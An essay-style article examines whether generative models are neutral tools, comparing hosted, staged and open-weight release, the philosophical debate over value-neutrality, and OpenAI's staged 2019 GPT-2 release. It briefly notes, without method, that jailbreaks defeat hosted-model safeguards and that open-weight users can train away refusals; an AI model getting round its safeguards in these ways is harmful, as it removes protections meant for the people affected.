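# The argument that technology is neutral, and decisions to release capable generative models

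## What does it mean to call a generative model a neutral tool?

The neutrality of technology, which philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, is the idea that artefacts are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that only the people who use them do right or wrong. In debates about artificial intelligence, it appears mostly as a defence. When somebody uses a company's text or image model to defraud or humiliate another person, the company or its supporters reply that the model is a neutral tool, so blame and restrictions belong with its users and not with the model or its release. This use-not-tool argument matters most when a developer decides who may have a new model and on what terms, because the developer cannot undo some of those decisions.

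### Models and their weights

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound, video or code in answer to a request. Developers train it on an enormous number of examples rather than writing its rules by hand. The model is a network of simple connected units, and during training an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are numbers called weights. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, explained in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights that these numbers determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

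The first and longest stage of training gives the network a broad base of information. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the network with further training, which takes far less computing power and can also teach it to decline harmful requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model's weights, such as filters that scan requests and answers, and staff or software that monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

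Most older AI systems did one job, such as scoring loan applications. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) attribute the newer models' wider range of uses to how developers train them. A language model learns by filling in missing words in ordinary text, without being trained for a particular application, and what it learns is useful for many. The same model can correct grammar and translate, or write spam and fraudulent "phishing" emails (examples from Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). This capacity to serve both beneficial and harmful purposes is called dual use.

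### What a developer keeps and gives up

Solaiman sorts releases into six levels, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose weights, code and training data anyone can download. The table compares the forms of release that come up most often in arguments about neutrality.

| Form of release | What the developer can see | What the developer can change | What the developer can withdraw |
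|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Requests, answers and accounts | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | One user's access, or the whole model |
| Staged | Whatever the current stage allows, plus research done between steps | The timing, size or audience of the next step | Later steps, and earlier ones if they were hosted |
| Open-weight | Almost nothing once a copy runs elsewhere | New versions only, which users may ignore | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

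A hosted model runs on machines operated by the developer or its suppliers, and people use it through the developer's website, app or programming interface. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the developer can therefore check who its users are, limit how much they use the model and block them. But users must hand over their data, and the model may change without notice. The safeguards also don't always work, because users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a hosted model to answer requests it should decline.

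Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up an open-weight model. NTIA identifies three consequences: people can adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned for, the developer can no longer control or see what they do with it, and they can run it on their own computers. Running it privately protects a hospital's records, but it also hides a fraudster's work. Companies often call such models "open source", though most withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions to the licence.

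Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Websites that distribute models can delete a file, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on. The developer cannot monitor a private copy, and its user can remove the filters and undo the model's training to refuse requests with a modest amount of further training. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists what a developer permanently gives up by publishing: the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, choose who uses the model and withdraw it.

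Not everyone can run a published model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on one's own hardware required at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, not including servers. Renting machines is often easier, and small models can run on a personal computer.

Staged release is more a schedule than a kind of access. The developer releases a model in steps, by model size or by group of users, and studies the effects of each step before taking the next. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If the last step is to publish the weights, the developer loses control of the model at that point.

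### The argument, step by step

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng makes the case for treating models as neutral tools. The letter opposes SB-1047, a California bill that could have made developers of large models liable if somebody used a model to do very great damage. Ng writes that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, which would prevent the production of dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng concludes that legislators should regulate applications, meaning products built for a particular need, and not the underlying technology.

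With the steps that usually stay unspoken put back in, the argument runs like this:

1. A generative model can serve good and bad purposes, and its user chooses which.
2. A thing whose purpose its user chooses has no moral value of its own.
3. So a generative model has no moral value of its own.
4. When someone does harm with a thing that has no moral value of its own, that person alone answers for the harm.
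5. So users alone answer for the harm they do with generative models.
6. Restrictions belong on the conduct of those who answer for the harm.
7. So governments and developers should restrict harmful uses, and should not restrict models or their release.

Line 3 is a moral claim, line 5 a claim about responsibility and line 7 a policy claim. Each step from one to the next needs an extra premise. The word "alone" in line 4 matters a good deal, since two people can both be to blame for the same harm. Ng's letter moves from the motor to liability to regulation within a few sentences and does not defend these premises separately. It does rely on two factual claims, that the beneficial uses of AI models vastly outnumber the harmful ones and that nobody knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt to harm. If both are true, they count in favour of lenient rules whether or not models are neutral.

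### Three claims that come apart

The three claims fit together so well for a kitchen knife that it is hard to notice they are separate. A knife has no malice, the person who stabs somebody is to blame, and a sensible law forbids stabbing but lets people cook.

The moral claim is as plausible for a quarry's explosives as it was for the knife, because the same charge can clear the way for a road or bring down a house. Suppose the quarry's manager leaves the explosives unlocked beside a public footpath, and a thief takes a case and blows up a house. The thief is guilty, but most people would also blame the manager, who could foresee the risk and could have prevented the theft with a padlock. They can blame the manager without thinking that explosives are evil, so they accept the moral claim but reject the claim about responsibility.

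In a second version of the story, the manager locked the store, posted a guard and counted the stock every night, and the thief cut through a wall. The thief alone is now responsible for the deaths, but it still does not follow that the state should wait for explosions and punish them afterwards. It may license buyers and cap the amount that any one site can hold, because a single theft can kill many people and a prison sentence brings none of them back. Someone can therefore accept the claim about responsibility and reject the policy claim. The knife and the explosives differ in how much harm one bad user can do and in whether anybody can step in before it happens, and neither consideration appears in the seven lines above.

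Some participants in the debate split the claims in this way. Ng takes his view of safety from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that a phishing email, as text, is an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. This point about safety is close to the moral claim but not the same. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to build safety measures into the model itself, and that the skill is in finding the right place for each measure.

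Narayanan and Kapoor still argue that developers, because they profit from the good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the bad ones, although the law has no means of making them do so. The field has no settled view on this question. Solaiman cites research in which about half of language technology researchers thought that professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

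The policy claim can also stand, at least in part, without the other two. Wang and colleagues want regulation to target use cases and their effects, for a practical reason. A model that screens job applicants and also writes children's stories raises quite different worries in each role. A rule for the model itself can only address what the roles share, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and these are poor guides to harm. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that models carry values or that developers share the blame.

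The comparison with a knife suits open-weight models best. A developer that publishes weights is roughly in the position of a knife maker who sells a knife and never sees it again. The developer of a hosted model is more like a knife maker who does the cutting to order, since its own system carries out each request. The uses of open-weight models are also the hardest to restrict, because the developer has given up its own means of doing so and leaves the work to police, courts, online platforms and potential victims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is also unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

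### Neutral laws

Lawyers use "technology neutrality" in a different sense, to describe laws that set out the result people must achieve or avoid without favouring one technical design over another. A limit on a factory's emissions is neutral in this sense if the owner may meet it with a filter, a cleaner fuel or a new process. This neutrality is a property of the rule, so its drafters need not assume that smoke is harmless or that chimneys are morally neutral.

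The two senses of "neutrality" are still easy to confuse. The paper *Whole-Person Education for AI Engineers* (2025) defines technological neutrality as a principle of regulation and then, under the same heading, disputes the claim that technologies are mere tools. An objection to that claim does not affect the regulatory principle.

The policy claim and technology-neutral law are easy to confuse because both focus on what people do with a technology, but they differ on release. A law could require every developer to test a new model, whatever its design, for its ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it to anyone. This law favours no technique, so a supporter of technology-neutral law could vote for it, but it puts a condition on release, which the policy claim rules out.

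### Reasons for openness that do not need neutrality

People who want developers to publish weights often don't need the argument that the use of a tool, not the tool itself, is good or bad. One of their other reasons is competition. Ng argued in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that some companies exaggerate the dangers of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source models, and that obstacles to openness would make it harder for other countries to catch up with the United States. Another reason is independent scrutiny, because letting outsiders examine a model makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws.

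Publishing models also helps research. Universities and small firms cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but they can adapt a published one to a neglected language or to medical note-taking. Even AISI, which warns that publishing models that are highly capable at hacking creates a lasting risk, relies on access to model weights for some of its safety research.

One of the most prominent arguments for giving others access to the most capable systems, according to Solaiman, is that it could stop the few rich organisations able to build them from gathering all the influence. Mark Zuckerberg builds on the same concern in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), an essay in favour of distributing superintelligence, or AI beyond human ability, as widely as possible. He writes that if only one person had such a system for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost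 anything, whereas if everyone had one, everyone's defences would improve. He also remarks that free people will have tools that serve for good or harm, but his confidence comes from his expectation that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. That forecast might be right about hacking and wrong about biological weapons. Zuckerberg himself asks for more humility about biology, and says that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

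Someone who favours openness on any of these grounds can weigh the benefit of a release against its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. They may then support publishing one model and oppose publishing the next. The use-not-tool argument, taken literally, gives no basis for such distinctions, since its premises apply equally to a weak model and a very dangerous one.

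## Do philosophers accept that technology is neutral?

Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) reports that philosophers of technology from different schools widely reject the thesis that technology is value-neutral, although it is still a platitude among developers and the general public. Sybren Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) cites two famous supporters from outside the field. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry writes that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

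A critic can accept both examples, because they show only that some things serve both good and bad ends, while the neutrality thesis is about all artefacts. Very few philosophers have argued for the thesis at length. The clear exception is the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". If Pitt is right, the early steps of the use-not-tool argument hold, from the user's choice of purpose to the claim that a model has no moral value of its own.

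### Pitt's challenge

Pitt argues that technological artefacts do not have values, contain them or have values embedded in them. He thinks a value is the wrong sort of thing for any artefact to have. By a value he means somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. An engineer may want a road to be safe and act on that wish at every stage of the design, but for Pitt the wish remains the engineer's and does not become part of the road.

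Miller reconstructs the reasoning as follows. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. People cannot do this, so artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's best-known support for the claim that nobody can find the values in a technology is a challenge to point to the racism in the plans of a bridge. A racist official supposedly built the bridge low to keep black people out of a park. The height marked on the plans is a distance, as are many other figures there, and Pitt sees no principled way to count the height as a human value and the depth of the roadbed as a mere number. He says of the finished bridge, "I see bricks and stones and pavement, etc. But where are the values".

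He adds that different people find different values in the same object. At his own university, Virginia Tech, the president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and the students may see in it everything they like about the place. Pitt asks whose values the stadium is supposed to contain. An artefact can also work against the value somebody reads into it. If the low bridges had prompted manufacturers to sell lower buses, the people the official wanted to exclude would have reached the park anyway.

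The "trivial sense" in Pitt's conclusion comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner's argument about evidence. Suppose engineers know one safe way to cast a concrete ceiling and hear of a much cheaper one. How much proof of safety they demand before switching depends on how they weigh lives against savings, so their ceiling reflects a value judgement. Pitt agrees, but he thinks that every human decision reflects value judgements in this way, and that the point is therefore not specific to technology.

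He also suspects his opponents' motives, because people who attribute values to machines can blame the machines for their own choices.

The answer depends largely on the definition of a value. If a value is an endorsement, as Pitt holds, and only people endorse things, then a bridge has no values by definition. Miller objects that this definition risks settling the question in advance. He also thinks it is wrong, since one can value the beauty of mathematics without being moved to do any. He prefers to call a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels makes a simpler correction, that values such as fairness and loyalty are the things people endorse, not the act of endorsing them. Neither correction proves that bridges have values, but both reopen the question, and Pitt's challenge to find the values still needs an answer.

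### Robert Moses's bridges

Robert Moses directed the building of roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. In the essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that Moses had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses, in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the beaches. This example became famous among philosophers. Winner also discussed technologies that seemed to him to require a certain social order whatever anyone intended, with nuclear power as the main example, but that part of the essay is less well remembered.

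Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story's sources. Winner had taken it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro had it from interviews with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who recalled measuring one of the bridges at eleven feet above the kerb. Koppelman told Caro this almost half a century after Moses had started building. Joerges found no earlier source for the intention attributed to Moses.

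Joerges also found a more ordinary explanation for the bridges' low height. American parks authorities routinely kept buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles off parkways, apparently with one exception, the road from Washington to George Washington's house at Mount Vernon. Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to, and civil engineers told Joerges that higher bridges would have cost a lot for no purpose. People could also reach the coast without the parkways, as Long Island had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads.

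Joerges himself called Moses a "structural racist", like practically every member of the East Coast establishment of the time, and mentioned that Moses had blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, which Caro read as a sign of bias. In a later reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. Winner returned to the bridges in a preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, and again relied on Koppelman's recollection, as reported by Caro.

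The intention is therefore historically unproven. Heyndels thinks this matters less than it seems, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and a merely possible example would refute that claim. The example could be an imaginary official who did exactly what Caro described. But Pitt's challenge applies to the imaginary bridge too. He would say that the racism belongs to the official and not to the bridge.

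Even on Joerges's version, the bridges show that a physical thing can outlast the decision behind it. A legislature can quickly repeal a ban on buses, but the bridges will still be too low for them. Miller uses this durability to answer the charge of triviality. Attitudes to race in the United States changed enormously after the 1920s, he writes, but the bridges did not. Designers could have made New York's subway accessible to disabled people from the start, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up. Other human decisions also express values, but people can usually revoke them more easily.

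A published model is like the bridges in that its developer cannot take it back. But its refusals, if they count as built-in values, are much less durable than a bridge because users can train them away.

### Dikes, benches and other designs

The Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes use the sea dike as an example of an object that is hard to separate from its value. A dike's function is to protect people from floods, and the value engineers design it for is safety from floods. One can describe a knife's function, cutting, without mentioning the good or bad ends it may serve, but one cannot describe the dike's function without referring to the value it serves. In their view, an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and it does.

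They think the value depends on human standards and on a setting in which people can use the artefact, and is not in the clay itself. Miller gives the example of a gun floating in outer space, which is neutral because it is far from anybody it could hurt. The dispute is about whether, where people can use an artefact, the value belongs partly to the artefact or only to what they do with it.

Under a test Miller proposes, an artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of his examples is a city bench with bars that divide it into single seats. The bars prevent homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never notice. Another example comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. These had more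 chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, to speed up cremation, and were not designed to keep each person's ashes separate, because there would be no funerals.

This is a fair reply to Pitt's question about the blueprint. Miller can say that the height of the overpass differs from the depth of the roadbed because a road needs a bed of a certain depth for reasons that have nothing to do with keeping anyone out. But the test is only as good as the search for other justifications, which can be hard. The furnaces pass because no innocent reason for them is left, while bars on a bench also help old people stand up, and Joerges found an innocent reason for the low bridges.

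A general-purpose language model is closer to the knife than to the dike. Its developer trains it to predict text, a function one can describe without naming any of its good or bad uses. The safeguards are more like the dike, since it is hard to explain the purpose of a filter for fraudulent emails without mentioning fraud. So a single system can be close to neutral in its general abilities and plainly value-laden in what its developer has added or left out.

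Heyndels reports an objection to van de Poel and Kroes from another philosopher, Michael Klenk. Klenk argues that if a value comes from the designer's intention, it can never change afterwards. By most accounts, for example, Alfred Nobel didn't intend people to kill each other with dynamite, but they did so on a large scale. A theory based only on Nobel's intentions will leave out most of what makes dynamite morally interesting. The objection is serious for generative models because users keep finding purposes that no designer had in mind.

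### What a gun does to the person holding it

In *Materializing Morality* (2006), Peter-Paul Verbeek starts from the idea of a script, which sociologists of technology use for the way an artefact prescribes certain actions to its users. A speed bump, for instance, has much the same effect as an order to slow down. Verbeek concludes that engineers do "ethics by other means", because their designs shape what people do and so give a material answer to the question of how to act. This gives designers a specific responsibility, since they write the scripts.

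Elsewhere Verbeek applies the idea to the slogan in Pitt's title. A gun changes a quarrel by making the person who holds it a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. If somebody is shot, Verbeek attributes the shooting to the person and the gun together, though he says he is not denying human responsibility.

Miller agrees with Verbeek about neutrality but has doubts about this method, because it relies on describing how people experience a technology. People can experience the same technology differently, and it is difficult to say whose account is correct. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. The American educator Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it gave him intoxicating power and that sooner or later he would have pulled the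 trigger.

But the weaker part of Verbeek's claim, that artefacts change what people can do and how easily, doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, because one can observe the results. Miller gives an example from athletics. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint finishes by eye. Soon after photo-finish cameras became available, a judge who relied on his eyes alone was no longer doing his job properly. The cameras changed what people could reasonably demand of a judge without forcing anyone to do anything.

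Pitt could accept all of this, because changing people's options is a causal effect, and a landslide that blocks a road does that too. Anyone who calls the camera value-laden needs a reason to treat it differently from the landslide.

### Which versions of the thesis survive

Heyndels supplies that reason. He thinks that Pitt's critics reached the right conclusion with poor arguments, and he rebuts several of Miller's. Miller had argued that a value can be present even when someone cannot identify it, using the example of a blind admirer of archery who cannot recognise an excellent archer. Heyndels answers that she might recognise one by touch or from the way the archer talks, and that "identifiable" never meant identifiable by everybody. For example, a programmer can tell from a social network's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though most people cannot.

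According to Heyndels, the mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but not whether the hammer is bad or broken, because that depends on what it is for. An artefact, unlike a landslide, is made by people for a purpose, and a description that leaves out the purpose leaves out what makes it an artefact.

Researchers routinely identify the purposes of artefacts. Historians use documents to work out what a planner wanted, as in the dispute about Moses, where there was evidence on both sides. Anthropologists find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in strengthening a group's sense of identity. Heyndels therefore argues that we can identify a moral value in an artefact from ordinary evidence if its original purpose was clearly good or bad and most people have kept using it for that purpose. The value can change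 if later uses differ from the original purpose and most of them deserve a different moral verdict, which is how Heyndels accounts for dynamite.

Heyndels extends the account, more cautiously, to unintended harm. In 2009 a widely watched video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. HP need not have intended this. He suggests that such a camera goes against the value of fairness because it contributes to a larger pattern of inequality.

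Pitt could still reply that a historian who reads Moses's papers learns something about Moses, and ask why this counts as finding a value in a bridge. Heyndels himself writes that the values in artefacts derive from what people do or culpably fail to notice, and that people are the ones who should be held responsible. The two philosophers agree on nearly everything that would matter to a judge or a legislator, but disagree about whether a thing's purpose is part of the thing. Heyndels has the better case, since it is odd to call a description of a dike complete if it doesn't mention floods, but this implies little about who should be liable for what.

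Some weaker versions of the thesis are compatible with Heyndels's argument. He denies only that every artefact must be neutral, so a particular artefact still may be, and those who reject Pitt's thesis can agree that some of the usual examples are. Another version holds that artefacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels does not refute this, but he doubts that anybody can weigh the values against each other, or that they would cancel in every case if somebody could. This view may be closest to what people mean when they call a model neutral because it is dual use. If so, they are claiming that the good and the bad in the model are equal in quantity, which has to be checked for each model and cannot be known in advance for all of them.

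He also points out that the thesis gets much harder to defend if "technology" means the whole system of equipment, organisations and people used to do a job. A hosted model, with its filters and the staff who monitor accounts, is a technology in this wider sense.

### The same people, lower costs

David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, defines neutrality by technology's effects rather than by where values are located. He counts technology as neutral if an invention can make the world worse on balance only when its users have vicious preferences or act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if we may condemn somebody just for having it. This definition makes neutrality easier to defend. Even the gas chambers count as neutral, because nobody would have built or used them without vicious preferences.

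Morrow then looks for inventions that do harm even when decent, well-informed people use them. In his model, which comes from economics, an invention reduces the money, time, effort or unpleasantness involved in reaching some goal. Suppose Iris lives three hours from New York and goes to her local theatre, though she would enjoy a Broadway show more. A fast train cuts the journey to one hour, so she starts going to Broadway, even though her tastes haven't changed.

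In the harmful case, fishing, industrial gear makes it easy to empty a large fishery, which is difficult with traditional gear. The crews would all do best in the long run if each took a limited share. But once enough of the others exceed their share, a crew that holds back loses income and saves no fish, so it has no reason to hold back. Everyone ends up worse off than before the new gear arrived, even if nobody is more selfish than average. Morrow uses television to illustrate a different weakness. It offers a small pleasure now, and people give up things that would have done them more good later, such as learning an instrument.

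A defender may say that selfishness and impatience are vices too. Morrow answers that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when the sacrifice would achieve nothing, and that a thesis is of little interest if it holds only when everyone is a saint. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2017 essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, is not entirely persuaded. He thinks a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and does it anyway deserves some censure. That seems right, but the censure due to one crew is small compared with the loss of a fishery.

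Most misuse of generative models is unlike overfishing, since a person who forges a document usually knows that it is wrong. Morrow sketches an extension of his model for people with mixed motives, who are tempted to do wrong and also have a conscience. He treats conscience as a penalty that a person pays, in addition to the other costs, for acting badly. A person then commits a forgery if

gain − cost − penalty of conscience > 0.

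In an invented example, a thousand people could each gain something from forging one reference from a former employer. At first, a convincing forgery takes 100 units of money, time and skill combined. Then a new tool reduces that to 1.

| People | Gain | Penalty of conscience | Result at cost 100 | Result at cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 10 | 40, so they forge | 139, so they forge |
| 95 | 60 | 20 | −60, so they do not | 39, so they forge |
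| 900 | 60 | 200 | −240, so they do not | −141, so they do not |

The number of forgeries rises from 5 to 100, although nobody has become greedier or less scrupulous. The 95 new forgers already had the same motives, but the cost had deterred them.

The number of forgers also rises in a jump. The 95 begin to forge only when the cost falls below 40, so a tool that cut it from 100 to 50 would have left the number at 5, and a further cut to 30 would have raised it to 100. For the same reason, a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. If getting round it adds 45 to the cost, the number goes back to 5.

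Strictly speaking, the forgery example doesn't refute neutrality even in Morrow's sense, because the forgers want something they shouldn't want and each of them is to blame. That is why he rests his main argument on the examples of fish and television. But the forgeries are more useful for a decision about release. Even if every forger is fully responsible, there are twenty times as many of them, and whoever supplied the tool could have expected an increase.

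Lower costs can do good in the same way. Danaher, crediting the researcher Miles Brundage, notes that cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce agreements such as fishing quotas, and that cheaper medicines reach more people. A complete table for a real generative model would need rows for people who write honest references in a language they barely speak. Morrow's model gives a reason to work out the total, but no reason to expect it to be bad.

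### An artefact and the decision to release it

Pitt's thesis is about artefacts. Releasing one is an action, and no philosopher in this debate holds that actions are morally neutral. Pitt himself thinks that values motivate people to act and that every human decision involves them. He could therefore think, without contradiction, that a set of model weights has no moral character and that the company that published it acted recklessly.

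Miller comes close to this point when he asks what is at stake in the debate. He allows that a believer in neutrality can tell engineers not to build a death camp because they should expect people to use it for evil. He thinks this is too weak, since it leaves the engineers weighing good uses against bad ones when they should refuse outright. He is surely right about death camps, but weighing seems to be what is needed for a system with a very large number of legitimate uses, and a believer in neutrality can do that as well as anyone else.

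So philosophy supports the use-not-tool argument less than it may appear to. Even if Pitt is right on every point and the model has no moral value of its own, it doesn't follow that users alone are responsible for the harm, because the maker has also done something. The defender still needs to justify the maker's conduct.

Meaning no harm counts in a maker's favour, but it doesn't always excuse the maker. A firm that sells an image editor and learns that forgers like it is easier to defend than a firm that advertises to forgers. But the quarry manager who left explosives unlocked beside a footpath meant no harm either. Heyndels remarks that ignorance is sometimes culpable, and that those who create new technologies for large numbers of people have a huge responsibility to assess the harm that may result. As with the photo-finish camera, the available tools matter here. Once developers have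 practical ways to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, a developer that hasn't tested has a weak excuse if it says it didn't know.

The defender can also say that the user chose freely, though Danaher notes that a system acting on its own preferences would undermine this argument. Free choice is a strong reason to blame the user, but it does not by itself clear the maker. Each of the 95 forgers could have declined, and nobody could have predicted what any one of them would choose. But someone who knew roughly how temptation and conscience were distributed could still have predicted about a hundred forgeries.

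Morrow rejects neutrality but adds two considerations in the maker's favour. The effects of an invention are very hard to predict, especially in the distant future, when it will interact with inventions nobody has yet thought of. And if society punished inventors whenever people misused their work, sensible engineers would stop inventing. Italy was using aeroplanes to kill people less than a decade after the Wright brothers first flew, and presumably few people hold the early aviators responsible. Morrow says these arguments are not decisive, and he suspects it is often easier to predict which of several designs will do the least harm than whether an invention will be bad on the whole. A developer about to release a model usually faces the easier kind of prediction, because the model already exists and can be studied, and the developer is choosing between a few forms of access whose effects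 can be compared.

The defence from free choice also weakens developers' claim to credit for a technology's benefits. Danaher asks whether users who don't take all the blame for a technology's bad effects can still claim all the credit for its good ones, and the same question applies to makers. Developers who defend a release usually mention the patients, students and small firms that it will help, but those benefits also come about only because other people freely choose to use the model well. A company that takes some of the credit for those choices cannot disown the forgeries merely because somebody else chose to commit them.

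## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages, and was it right?

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with a record of sharing its work, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish it. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. When researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fluent news report featuring an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz.

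OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. People could already do all of this, but OpenAI worried that they could now do it much more cheaply, as in Morrow's forgery example. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, but expected that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the problem.

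*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, later described another motive. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that people had advised against a release before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". OpenAI's staff expected models to improve quickly and wanted researchers to get used to careful release before much depended on it. So even if GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, that alone would not make the decision a mistake.

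| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published a paper, but withheld the training code and data |
| May | 355 million | Gave selected partners the two larger versions and published sample outputs from all four |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

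The sizes are the ones OpenAI used from August. Its earlier announcements gave slightly lower figures for all but the largest version.

### What the critics argued

Some people answered with the use-not-tool argument. In *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum of the teaching and research group fast.ai, one person wrote that cars, planes and rockets can all kill people, but "that doesn't mean we don't drive, fly, or explore outer space". The possibility of misuse is not enough reason to give up a technology, but the comparison is a poor argument for unrestricted release, since drivers and pilots need licences.

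The better-known critics mostly had other reasons. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), thought that society should tightly restrict "destructive" technologies such as nuclear weapons. He put GPT-2 among the "deceptive" ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows about them, and compared it to Photoshop. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, but Photoshop did much less damage because everyone had heard of it. Zhang would even have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had named a date for the release.

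Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that people can learn to distrust photographs and still talk to each other, but they rely on written and spoken language for almost everything they tell one another. He worried most about fake public support. Somebody had flooded a US regulator with comments against net neutrality, which could be identified as fake because they used almost the same wording. Paying people to write varied comments is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce them at almost no cost, so pointing out that liars already had other means was a weak answer.

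Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the model's abilities. One joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a collection of Wikipedia articles by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now." The figure refers to perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower scores are better. The joke was accurate about the Wikipedia test, but LAMBADA, which requires a model to follow a longer passage, is more relevant to writing a fake article. GPT-2 cut the record on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6, while people score about 1 or 2. Zhang pointed out that the unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of samples and that GPT-2's unselected output was closer to the showcased stories than he had written.

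Others complained that OpenAI had shut researchers out. *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (The Lowdown Blog, 2019) quotes Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also worked at Nvidia, as saying that academics were at "a big disadvantage". EFF, the digital-rights organisation, noted that a few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement while academics could not, and that one resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse". It also objected that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment to support it. These criticisms were justified, and would have been just as justified if the model had been dangerous. OpenAI partly addressed them in May, when it began sharing the larger versions with outside partners.

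Shevlane found that many AI researchers thought the effects of their work on society came later and were beyond their control. Like the argument that harm comes from how a tool is used and not from the tool itself, this view puts the blame on somebody else, but it rests on the scientist's lack of power rather than on the model being neutral. Staged release assumes instead that a laboratory can affect what happens by choosing when and how to publish.

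### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A person had picked out some of the better samples to imitate a propagandist, so the result does not show that the model could run a campaign without human help. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* adds that readers could notice grammatical or factual mistakes and still conclude that a story was authentic.

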